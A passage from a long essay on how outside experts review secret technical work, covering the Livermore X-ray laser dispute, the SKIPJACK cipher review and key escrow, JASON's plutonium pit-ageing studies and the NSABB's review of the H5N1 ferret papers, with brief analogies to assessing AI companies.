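Teller told the auditors that for him, as a theoretical physicist, the basic scientific question was whether anyone could demonstrate an X-ray laser. He said Livermore had done so and only "engineering" remained. Batzel argued that Keyworth, also a physicist, had already been briefed on the programme and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist". He said that Teller's later letters violated no laws of physics and contained many qualifiers. He objected to Woodruff's draft to Nitze because it discussed funding outside the normal budget process, and preferred that Woodruff make his point in person.

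Batzel's argument about Keyworth is reasonable, but Nitze and McFarlane were not physicists. The Department of Energy had commissioned two inquiries in 1987, and in one of them John Foster reported that the officials did not feel misled and thought the presentations were like those of other experts promoting "visionary" technology. However, people who have been misled do not always know it, and Foster was a former director of Livermore. George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, conducted the other inquiry. He thought Batzel had acted within his authority but conceded that the record would have been more complete if it had included more of Woodruff's views in writing.

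GAO's 1988 findings weakened Woodruff's case. The auditors found that Livermore's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of the ones he was challenging. In January 1984 Woodruff himself wrote to Keyworth and others that two of the three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Official estimates generally supported Teller's timing for Excalibur, the less ambitious version of the laser, although those estimates assumed funding that never came. Livermore scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate.

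But GAO compared Teller's and Wood's statements with the laboratory's official account, which it took as the standard, and did not try to determine whether the statements were true. If both were too optimistic, the comparison would not reveal the problem, just as two laboratories that share an error can agree on a wrong answer. GAO also did not search the official records for anything like the desk-sized weapon, Teller's boldest claim. When a congressional committee asked Batzel about it in 1986, he said no data supported it.

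Readers without a clearance also cannot check how close Teller's date for Excalibur was to the laboratory's, because the unclassified report replaces both with "in the foreseeable future". In 1989 Representative Pete Stark led an effort to have GAO retract the report as inaccurate, misleading and biased. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

### Catching an error and correcting a claim

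Livermore had people with the clearances and skills to correct the power readings, and another explosion was coming that could show whether they were right. To correct what Teller had told Nitze, someone had to give Nitze a contrary statement, and Batzel decided what went out in writing. The reviews by the rival laboratory that began in 2008 also go to the director first.

The lack of a public outlet is only part of the explanation. By his own account, Woodruff went through Teller's letter with Nitze in detail, and publishing his objections might not have convinced Nitze either. But a spoken correction leaves no written reply on file, and McFarlane and Casey never heard the objections from Woodruff himself. Scientists outside the programme couldn't join the argument because they didn't know what Teller had claimed. Both GAO reviews followed press reports based on inside information, which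 suggests that leaks prompted scrutiny that the internal system had not.

Livermore responded by planning a written policy to separate management's official views from scientists' personal ones. The policy would help an official see whose opinion a letter contained, but not whether the opinion was sound. An AI company could have a similar problem if its testers corrected a faulty score among themselves while a regulator kept relying on the old one.

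### How many people can judge?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for a study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They argue that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. One designer said the computer codes explained 95 percent of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. An explosion within 25 percent of the predicted energy counted as "pretty good". Because the instruments mostly recorded a total, several models could fit the same test result, and some could be badly wrong in other conditions.

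Designers learned from experience which parts of a code to trust. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

If the interviewees are right, an outsider would need more than a clearance and a complete set of files to be a competent judge, and nearly everyone competent would work for one of the two design laboratories. But MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that the testimony may be self-serving, because some of it was part of a campaign against a test ban.

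They therefore also looked at countries that had tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet and British programmes both took longer than the original project. Soviet scientists took four years, despite having a detailed description from a spy. The British took five, despite having veterans of Los Alamos, partly because they were short of staff and money. However, every foreign programme's first test seems to have succeeded, including those of France and China, whose designers had no extensive contact with an earlier successful team. These histories are fairly strong evidence that practical skill matters. They are weaker evidence that only insiders can judge the work, since the British visitor who found Sandia's mathematical error had never worked on weapons systems.

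In *Nuclear Rites*, a study of the community of scientists at Livermore, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (1996) argues that the daily practice of secrecy reshapes the identity of new weapons scientists, even though they interpret the rules differently. His 2003 chapter, *The Death of the Authors of Death*, is about prestige and creativity among these scientists. Researchers in open science build reputations by publishing papers under their own names, but a weapons designer's most important work may circulate only among cleared colleagues, who may be the only people who know the designer's reputation.

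This helps explain why Teller and Woodruff were so unevenly matched. Teller was famous and could write to the White House on his own authority, while Woodruff's authority came largely from a post he had to give up to protest. Gusterson's fieldwork is good evidence of how weapons scientists see themselves and one another, but it cannot show how often secrecy leads them to wrong technical conclusions.

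### Are closed communities more candid?

Energy Secretary John Herrington wanted the scientists to argue in private. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Scientists may well criticise each other more freely if opponents of their programme cannot quote them.

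There is some evidence for this. A designer told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men cry at the reaction to their proposals. But harsh criticism of a colleague's proposal doesn't show that anyone felt free to criticise Teller.

Woodruff's own letters are better evidence. In early 1985 he circulated a draft inside Livermore that warned, of Super-Excalibur, that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". GAO quotes only a milder caution from the version he sent to the Department of Energy a few days later, that the physics might prove more difficult. Woodruff was apparently franker with his colleagues than with the officials who funded the work.

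Research on X-ray lasers outside the weapons programme offers a rough comparison. In 1972 a University of Utah team reported an X-ray laser, but scientists soon lost interest after other laboratories could not reproduce the result. In July 1984 Livermore produced X-ray lasing with a large laser instead of a bomb, and a team member described the experiments at a public meeting that October. The strongest emission was not at the wavelength the team had predicted. Physicists worked on the discrepancy in the open literature for years, and Nilsen reports that independent experiments at another facility helped confirm the explanation.

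In these open cases, anyone interested could learn that a claim had failed or needed revision. Besides secrecy, the cases differed in how often researchers could run experiments. Livermore's large laser could fire several times a day, while the weapons team had waited more than two years between Dauphin and its next test.

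## Can a few cleared outsiders vouch for a secret to the public?

Woodruff's objections to the X-ray laser claims mostly stayed inside the government until someone leaked them. In 1993, by contrast, the Clinton administration showed a secret to five outside experts and asked them to tell the public whether it was sound.

The secret was SKIPJACK, a cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks other people's. A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret string of ones and zeros, so that only someone with the key can read it. SKIPJACK was part of the Clipper chip, which the government wanted manufacturers to build into telephones and computers. The chip would protect calls from eavesdroppers but let police with legal authority decode them. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, each chip would have its own key, and two agencies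 would each hold half of it. At the start of every call, the chip would send an encrypted packet called the law enforcement access field. Police who had obtained both halves of the chip's key could use the packet to recover the key to that call.

The government kept the SKIPJACK cipher secret partly because anyone who knew it could build a device that used it without the access field. Customers therefore had to trust a cipher they could not examine. To reassure them, the President promised that "respected experts" from outside the government would see the details and publish their findings.

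### Five reviewers and five weeks

The *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes how the review worked. The acting director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal standards for encryption, sent invitations, and five people accepted. They met for three days in June at a research centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses. SKIPJACK's designer explained the whole cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the agency's attempts to break it. The five then worked separately for about four weeks, met for another three days in July, and issued their report on July 28.

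| Reviewer | Employer | Work between the two meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Brickell | Sandia National Laboratories | Specified a set of tests |
| Dorothy Denning | Georgetown University | Refined and ran the tests at the NSA, and analysed the cipher's structure |
| Stephen Kent | BBN Communications | Visited the NSA to compare SKIPJACK with secret ciphers he already knew |
| David Maher | AT&T | Developed a method of assessing risk, while still working on AT&T's Clipper telephone |
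| Walter Tuchman | Amperif | Investigated whether someone could extract the design from a chip |

All five were competent, but their independence is harder to judge. Sandia is one of the government's weapons laboratories. AT&T was about to sell a telephone containing the chip, and Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government had agreed to buy many of them in return for the company's cooperation. Denning later defended Clipper before Congress. The evidence may have persuaded her, or the government may have invited someone who was already sympathetic, and outsiders can't tell which. They did at least know who the reviewers were. Farber circulated the five names on a mailing list in *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm* (1993), a month before the report came out.

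The reviewers ran their tests on an NSA supercomputer, and the agency's staff helped program them. SKIPJACK's output looked random and showed no correlation with the key or the message. The all-zeros and all-ones keys, which might have been weak, were not. The reviewers also considered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker studies how small changes to a message alter the output, and concluded that it would be no faster than trying every key. Although tests like these can expose a bad cipher, passing them doesn't establish that a cipher is good, since one with a deliberately hidden weakness could still produce output that looks random.

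Brickell and colleagues admitted that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would have taken many years of work and was "not feasible" in the time they had, so they concentrated on reviewing the agency's own process. The NSA told them that dozens of people had tried to break SKIPJACK and that many had spent at least a year on it. Even if the five reviewers had worked full time from their first meeting until the report, they would have put in about half a person-year in total. So when they told the public that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack, they were relying heavily on the NSA's account of its own work. A review of this kind would probably not catch an agency that was hiding something, though it can catch a careless one.

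### The 36-year estimate

An attacker with no shortcut has to try every key, and the reviewers gave a numerical estimate of how hard that would be. They compared SKIPJACK with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's published cipher, some of whose design choices were also secret.

A key of N bits has 2^N possible values. SKIPJACK's 80-bit keys are 24 bits longer than DES's 56-bit keys, so SKIPJACK has 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 24 halvings, or 36 years, to cancel out that difference. By this calculation, trying every SKIPJACK key would cost as much in 2029 as trying every DES key did in 1993.

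The result depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. It is 24 years if the cost halves every year and 48 if it halves every two years. It also only compares SKIPJACK with DES. The reviewers concluded that for the next 30 to 40 years there was no significant risk of anyone breaking SKIPJACK by trying every key, which required DES itself to be safe in 1993. They thought it was because nobody had demonstrated an ability to break it, but an intelligence agency that could break DES would have kept quiet. An attacker willing to pay about a thousand times the 1993 cost of breaking DES could also break SKIPJACK ten halvings sooner, around 2014.

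Anyone who knew the key length could do this calculation and dispute it. The reviewers' access mattered for their other two conclusions, that no shortcut was likely and that the cipher would stay strong even if its design became public.

### What happened when the cipher became public

The government declassified SKIPJACK on June 24, 1998, and NIST published the design on its website. The next day Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, reported an attack they found after "several hours of analysis". SKIPJACK scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds, and cryptographers often attack a version with fewer rounds to see how much protection the extra rounds provide. The team could break a 16-round version faster than by trying every key. They called the result "very initial" but thought it might mean SKIPJACK lacked a large safety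 margin.

By 1999 three of the team had an attack on 31 rounds of SKIPJACK. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) gives the full account. The attack relies on the fact that if two blocks differ only in the second of their four parts as they enter round 5, they cannot differ only in the first part after round 28. An attacker collects pairs of encrypted blocks and rules out the keys that would have produced this impossible result. After enough pairs, only about an eighth of the keys remain, and the attacker tries them one by one.

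This attack takes about 2^78 steps, which is four times faster than trying all 2^80 keys. Nobody could have used it in practice, because the victim would have to encrypt at least 17 billion blocks of the attacker's choosing and the attacker would need more than two million terabytes of memory. Against all 32 rounds, the attack doesn't work even in theory, because it takes longer than trying every key. Each pair eliminates about 65,000 keys instead of about four billion, while the work on each pair falls by much less.

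Biham and colleagues also listed the other attacks published as of 2005. Only one applied to the full cipher. It was a general technique that works on any cipher, and its preparation alone takes as many steps as trying every SKIPJACK key. The reviewers' conclusion about shortcuts therefore still held after seven years of attacks by people who were free to publish.

But the conclusion had given readers no idea of the safety margin, because "no significant risk" could describe a cipher with one round to spare or with sixteen. Biham and colleagues also found that a personal computer could break the cipher in seconds if they removed three of its 320 exclusive-or operations, which are a simple way of combining bits. This could mean that the design was fragile, or that the NSA's designers knew exactly which operations they needed.

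SKIPJACK held up, which is good evidence for the NSA's work but weaker evidence for the review, because five people with so little time would probably have approved a cipher with a subtle flaw as well. They could hardly have found the 31-round attack, since nobody had yet published a general method for using impossible differences in this way. Open publication also exposed mistakes by the critics. In 2001 the cryptographer Granboulan found that several published attacks on SKIPJACK, by a different team, did not work as described. Until 1998 nobody without access to the secret design could have checked the five reviewers' analysis in the same way.

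### The part the reviewers postponed

The 1993 report covered only the cipher. The reviewers knew that users' security also depended on the chips, the access field, the escrow agencies and the police equipment, but the government was still designing some of these. The reviewers promised to cover the whole system in a final report.

In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow system. The NSA had given him sample cards containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish his results. He did not know how SKIPJACK worked, but the cards let him test whether someone could use the cipher without sending a genuine access field. A receiving chip would not decode a call unless the field passed a check. Blaze found the check was weak enough that a user could, by trial and error, produce a false field that passed it but was useless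 to the police, while the call kept SKIPJACK's full protection.

The finding undermined one of the reviewers' arguments for secrecy. They had written that the cipher "must be classified" partly because disclosure would let people build devices that evaded escrow, but Blaze had evaded escrow without knowing the cipher's design. The finding did not affect their other reason, that publication would reveal techniques the NSA used to protect classified information.

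In May 1994, a month after Blaze wrote his paper, Denning told Congress that the reviewers had examined how chips created the access field and "found no vulnerabilities" (*Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*, 1994). The reviewers had checked whether the system protected its users, and she meant that the field would not expose users' keys. Blaze had checked whether users could defeat the system, and his method did not expose their keys either. But a member of Congress could easily have taken her to mean that the field was sound in every respect.

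Soon afterwards the New York Times reported the flaw on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could defeat the feature, but only with substantial time and trouble. Blaze thought it would take very little effort, even for a computer of the time. If researchers had already recognized the weakness, officials knew about it before most of the public, who first heard of it from a newspaper.

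Denning also told Congress that the reviewers were still examining the whole escrow system. There is no sign that their final report ever appeared. The government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade, so the five reviewers' only public report covered the cipher, which turned out to be the strong part of the system.

Blaze had no access to the classified design, but he had a working device, permission to publish and the freedom to choose his question. His employer also protected him. Some AT&T executives could not see why a researcher would publicise a flaw in technology the company was selling, but the managers of Bell Laboratories supported him. The cleared reviewers could study the cipher's structure and other things that Blaze could not, but they did not raise his question in anything they published.

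### JASON and the ageing of plutonium

The government assembled the SKIPJACK reviewers for a single job, but JASON has advised the government since 1960. JASON is the group of cleared academics that the National Academies did not count as full peers of the weapons designers. It does most of its work in summer studies under government contracts, and about half of its reports are unclassified, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*.

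JASON has repeatedly studied how long plutonium pits last. The United States stopped making them in large numbers in 1989, so if the existing ones wear out soon, it will need an expensive new factory. The Scientific American opinion article *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* traces the concern to an old official assumption that pits lasted 45 to 60 years.

In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore finished five years of classified research on how long pits last. The NNSA announced their conclusion that the majority of pits in most weapons would last at least 85 years. JASON had reviewed the work, and in its public report, *Pit Lifetime*, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) judged that most pit types had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". This doesn't conflict with the laboratories' figure, which was also a minimum. They wrote that the laboratories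 had proposed or begun remedies for the other types.

JASON had far more time than the SKIPJACK reviewers, with five rounds of briefings over two years. It reviewed records of test explosions that used pits of various ages, measurements of old and artificially aged plutonium, and computer simulations. But all of this evidence came from the laboratories, and the NNSA wrote the questions. The SKIPJACK reviewers could run the cipher themselves, whereas JASON's academics could criticise a plutonium measurement but had no second measurement to compare it with.

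This matters because a pit's lifetime depends on more than the plutonium. JASON defined it as the time until the laboratories' ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, falls to 1. If the margin starts at M₀ and falls by S each year, and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is

T = (M₀ − U)/S.

If a weapon has a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 10, and ageing removes 0.1 from the margin each year, its lifetime is 200 years. If a reviewer raises the uncertainty to 25, the lifetime falls to 50 years. Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with small margins, different ways of handling errors would give different lifetimes. They also wanted the laboratories to age samples artificially by the equivalent of a century or more, to avoid extrapolating from younger material.

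In 2018 a Senate committee requested a new JASON study with estimates of minimum and likely pit lifetimes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018). The NNSA (2020) told Congress that this was too much for one summer, and that JASON and Senate staff had agreed to start with a short letter. In the letter, dated November 2019, JASON reported no "impending issues" for the stockpile but warned that the laboratories' computer codes might not be valid for aged pits. The letter gave no new lifetime estimates, and its formal findings were in a secret appendix. An NNSA official blamed a lack of data, according to the Scientific American article, while JASON wrote that research on ageing had "not been sufficiently prioritized over the past decade".

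The letter also urged the government to restart pit manufacture "as expeditiously as possible". JASON's reason was that rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long that some pits would reach the age of eighty even if all went well. But readers could not see how the secret findings supported the urgency, and a commentator in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020) called the letter "conclusory". Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the NNSA still used the letter as part of its case for making new pits. The panel had been asked for a number but supplied a policy recommendation, and officials could cite its authority for that instead.

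### Who pays the panel, and who releases its report

A standing group exists before a question arises, so officials have less chance to pick members who will give the answer they want. But the group still needs contracts. In 2019, during the plutonium study, the Pentagon cancelled the contract that supported JASON. The NNSA then funded the group until January 2020, according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, and so began paying for a review of its own programme. JASON still criticised the NNSA's priorities, which is some evidence of independence. It also endorsed the agency's plan to make pits, and outsiders who can't read the findings have no good way to judge whether the evidence required that endorsement.

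The NNSA also controls what the public reads. Congress commissioned a full study, and JASON finished it in March 2026. In July the NNSA provided a copy of the unclassified summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), with every finding and recommendation blanked out. The markings cite the Freedom of Information Act exemption for internal government deliberations, not the one for classified information. The NNSA released the text on August 7 in response to freedom-of-information requests, according to *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), a press release from Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes the new factories. Liang notes that the agency is still withholding the full report.

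The restored text was less helpful to the NNSA's case than the 2019 letter. JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. It still advised establishing the ability to make pits, but said this "may be needed" to deal with future problems. The summary gives no pit lifetimes, and JASON expects updated assessments by 2030. JASON also called for "rigorous external peer review" of some of the statistical work, especially where the laboratories reuse old data collected for other purposes.

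The SKIPJACK reviewers were publicly promised, before they began, that they could report what they found, whereas an agency could decide how much of JASON's findings to release after the work was done. This difference also matters for embedded assessors at AI companies, whose contracts may let the company redact or delay what they write.

### Asking whether the secret matters

The SKIPJACK review did not make Clipper popular. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records a "significant negative response" to the escrow standard from industry and users. Some critics distrusted an unpublished NSA cipher, but many objections weren't about the cipher's strength. Blaze recalls people asking why criminals would use a system the government had announced it could decode, how the agencies would protect an enormous store of keys, and why anyone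 would buy a special chip when software was becoming fast enough to do the encryption.

Congress had commissioned the National Research Council's study in November 1993, four months after the SKIPJACK report, and had directed the NSA to cooperate fully. The committee's 16 members included a retired deputy director of the NSA, a former US attorney general, executives from technology companies, and Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer whom Denning had consulted about tests for SKIPJACK. The members' backgrounds varied much more than those of the five SKIPJACK reviewers, so it is harder to dismiss their agreement as the result of careful selection. Thirteen members held security clearances.

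Officials in a dispute about secret matters can always reply that their critics would agree if they knew the classified facts. The cleared members considered this argument and concluded that people could debate national cryptography policy reasonably without classified information, because the secret details were "not central to making policy arguments one way or the other". The National Research Council accepted that classified material was important for operations in specific cases.

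This required less trust from the public than the SKIPJACK report had. Readers had to take the cleared members' word that the secrets would not change the argument, but they and the three members without clearances could examine the argument itself. The committee recommended making strong encryption broadly available, and anyone could dispute that conclusion using open evidence. It could keep the secrets out of its argument because it was judging a policy. The SKIPJACK reviewers could not have done so, because whether a cipher has a shortcut depends on its design, and SKIPJACK's design was secret.

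## What happened when a biosecurity board tried to restrict the H5N1 papers?

By late 2011, two university teams had sent the journals Science and Nature full accounts of bird flu experiments that someone might misuse to start a pandemic. Unlike the algorithm the SKIPJACK reviewers examined, the results were not classified, so US officials could only ask the scientists and editors to hold back part of them.

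The H5N1 flu virus seldom infected people and did not spread easily between them, but more than half of the people known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency that funds medical research, had paid for both projects.

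### A board that could only advise

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. The US government had set up the board after the 2001 anthrax attacks to advise on dual-use research. Its members included biologists, a public health specialist and a retired judge. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that they had security clearances, so they could hear intelligence about threats that most biologists never see.

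*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal authority over what journals print. Officials asked for its opinion, and according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors wanted it too. Editors could ignore such advice. In 2005, the US health department had asked another journal not to publish a study of how someone might poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger.

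Classification would not have solved the problem either. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had co-written an influential report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that the United States can classify only its own research, and Fouchier's laboratory was Dutch.

The board became involved so late because nobody was required to consult it earlier. In 2007 it had proposed a system for identifying worrying research, but the proposal was still awaiting an official response when the manuscripts arrived, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* Few journals were prepared to catch such papers themselves. In a survey Holtcamp describes, only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term.

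By then the viruses existed, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The board could influence only how many people learned the details.

### Is it sound, and is it safe to print?

A journal's referees normally judge whether the finding in a manuscript like Fouchier's is right. The board had to judge a separate question, whether publication would help someone do harm.

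Clear and complete methods give a referee a reason to recommend a paper and a biosecurity reviewer a reason to worry about it. But the board could not judge the risk without deciding what the experiments had shown, because a recipe for a virus that spreads poorly or causes mild illness is less dangerous than a recipe for one that kills.

In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* says the board was asking whether the knowledge could let someone build a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than the one of 1918. The members also saw that the public would benefit from the conclusions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that scientists had not known until then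 whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

Redaction would have hidden the details behind that conclusion from most scientists, so the board wanted researchers with a legitimate need to receive them privately.

The health department endorsed the advice, and the journals and authors voluntarily agreed to follow it. Science agreed on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them as part of their work. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also agreed to pause this type of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

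### How deadly were the viruses?

In its account of the media reaction, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier, who had described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The New York Times ran an editorial about "an engineered doomsday". Natural H5N1 killed 60% of its victims, by the World Health Organization's figure, and a reader could easily conclude that a virus this deadly could now spread through the air like ordinary flu.

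That conclusion combined two uncertain claims. The 60% figure left out people who caught H5N1 and never saw a doctor, so the true death rate might have been lower. And a virus that has changed in one respect may have changed in others. Kawaoka's version did not kill any ferrets. Accounts of how deadly Fouchier's was differed, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), but it was lethal at least when researchers put a large dose into the animals' windpipes. Fouchier's paper, which Science eventually published, reported that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died.

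Fouchier's words started the misunderstanding, but secrecy made it harder to correct. Outsiders could not look up how many ferrets had died, and the government's request to withhold the details probably made the frightening version seem more credible. Virologists who doubted it had no published data to cite.

The viruses could still have been dangerous. Results in ferrets don't reliably predict what will happen in people, and a pandemic strain that killed one in fifty patients would still be a catastrophe. But the public was debating whether to suppress a paper while badly informed about its contents.

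### The meeting in Geneva and the second vote

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought scientists and public health officials together in Geneva to discuss the two studies. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Afterwards, 22 participants from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The authors revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the board to review the new versions.

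The board met in private on March 29 and 30. Members read the revised manuscripts, questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, and heard from flu experts, journal editors and security specialists. They also saw unpublished field data on H5N1 and received a classified briefing. They then voted unanimously that Kawaoka's paper should be published in full, and 12 to 6 that Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions should be published after some scientific clarifications. Fouchier was also not to add anything that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

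The board published the reasons of both sides:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Did Fouchier's virus combine airborne spread with severe disease? | Apparently not | Apparently yes, and it seemed as harmful as the original virus |
| Could someone soon misuse his paper? | It did not appear so | Yes |
| Would the details help officials track H5N1 in nature? | They might, and could also guide vaccine stockpiles | They might, but probably not soon, and they could distract from more important natural changes |
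| Would withholding them damage international cooperation? | Yes, seriously | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to come soon |

The first row is a question of fact, but 18 people who had the full manuscript and the author in the room could not agree on it. The later report that no ferret died after catching the virus through the air supports the majority's view. The minority may have given more weight to the animals that received the virus directly, or to what H5N1 does in people.

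New evidence was clearly part of the reason for the reversal. Even the six members who still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full supported publishing Kawaoka's. They thought Kawaoka's data were less immediately useful to an attacker because his viruses were less virulent.

But the board also had a practical reason. Ken Berns, a member and a geneticist at the University of Florida, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the task. In December the members had been choosing between full publication and selective sharing, but by March the realistic alternative was giving the details to almost nobody. A member could therefore have changed their vote without thinking the paper any less dangerous.

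### Was the meeting unbalanced?

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, thought NIH had arranged the March meeting to get the government out of a difficulty. In a letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". An anonymous source leaked the letter to Nature, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

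*NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that Osterholm complained mainly about who had advised the board. He said the experts who discussed whether other laboratories could easily repeat the work did similar research themselves, so restrictions on publishing would have affected them too. He also said nobody working on the front line of H5N1 control had tested the claim that the details would help. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever heard, partly because it left out scientists who might copy the experiments without proper precautions. Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but the outlet also reported NIH's rebuttal at length.

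Patterson rejected the charge in a reply summarised in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that NIH had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had found no comments from Osterholm. She argued that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality, and that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented disease control. She could not discuss the classified briefing, but said many members had called it "thorough and helpful". She also denied that the board had reconsidered its December advice, saying it was judging different manuscripts.

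Patterson's answer about the agenda is fair but limited, because a chance to comment on a list of speakers doesn't make the speakers disinterested. Osterholm's point about the flu researchers is stronger, because whether others could repeat the work was central to the vote. The problem he raises is also hard to fix, because the people who best understand an experiment's difficulty are usually those who do similar experiments. Likewise, the designers at Los Alamos and Livermore are the only full peers for each other's warheads.

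Outsiders cannot settle the argument about the classified briefing, because the two sides described it in opposite terms and neither could say what was in it. The rest of the dispute was unusually open. Within five weeks of the vote, the public could read the vote count, the minority's reasons, Osterholm's complaint and NIH's answer. Both this dispute and Woodruff's objections to the X-ray laser needed a leak to become public, but Woodruff's objections took years to come out.

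On April 19, 2012, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### Why nobody built the sharing system

Selective sharing had wide support. In January 2012 Patterson was discussing how to develop it, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Official Discusses Reaction To Bird Flu Studies* (2012), and in March both the majority and the minority of the board called it a critical need. By then officials had concluded that they could not build a system for it quickly, if at all.

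Someone first had to decide who would get the details. A short list would be easier to protect but would exclude people who could use the information or find mistakes in it. The journal Science wanted access for every responsible scientist who needed the details and asked for them, which could include researchers at many institutions. Each recipient could pass the details on, and the government would have had little control over recipients abroad.

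Many of the people with the best claim to the information worked in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Patterson warned that the United States could appear to be withholding vital health information from the places most at risk. The board's majority thought this could damage international cooperation against flu. The problem would have been very visible if an American official had been approving or refusing requests from those countries' health ministries.

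The law was a further obstacle. NSABB said many of the open questions were legal but did not list them. Export control was probably one of them, since the papers could have lost their exemption from licensing if they were redacted, making it harder to send the missing parts to a foreign laboratory.

Finally, no organisation wanted to run the restricted-access system. Whoever ran it would have taken the blame for a leak, and also for refusing a scientist who might have spotted an outbreak earlier. The board recommended restricted access before anyone had agreed to provide it, and within four months the only workable choices were to publish the papers or suppress them. The reporting tiers that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for AI biology tests also depend on somebody deciding who belongs to a trusted network.

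### The Dutch export licence

The one binding restriction on Fouchier's paper came from the Dutch government, which told him that he needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to Science, an American journal. He applied under protest, arguing that the rules exempt basic scientific research. The government granted the licence in late April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government and held that the exemption for basic research did not cover the paper. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

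The Dutch government had legal power that the American board lacked, since Fouchier could have broken the law by sending his paper abroad without an export licence. But export licensing is poorly suited to reviewing science. It applies when information crosses a border, regardless of how dangerous the information is, and trade officials make the decision. American cryptographers had already fought the US government over similar controls.

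### Moving the review before the experiment

NSABB had long argued that publication was the wrong stage at which to look for dangerous research. On March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second review, the White House issued a policy that told agencies to screen the life-science research they funded. Epstein traces how this developed into a series of rules:

| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
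| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Told agencies to review funded work on 15 pathogens and toxins that might have any of seven effects, such as easier spread |
| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | Set seven conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's, with a review above the funding agency |
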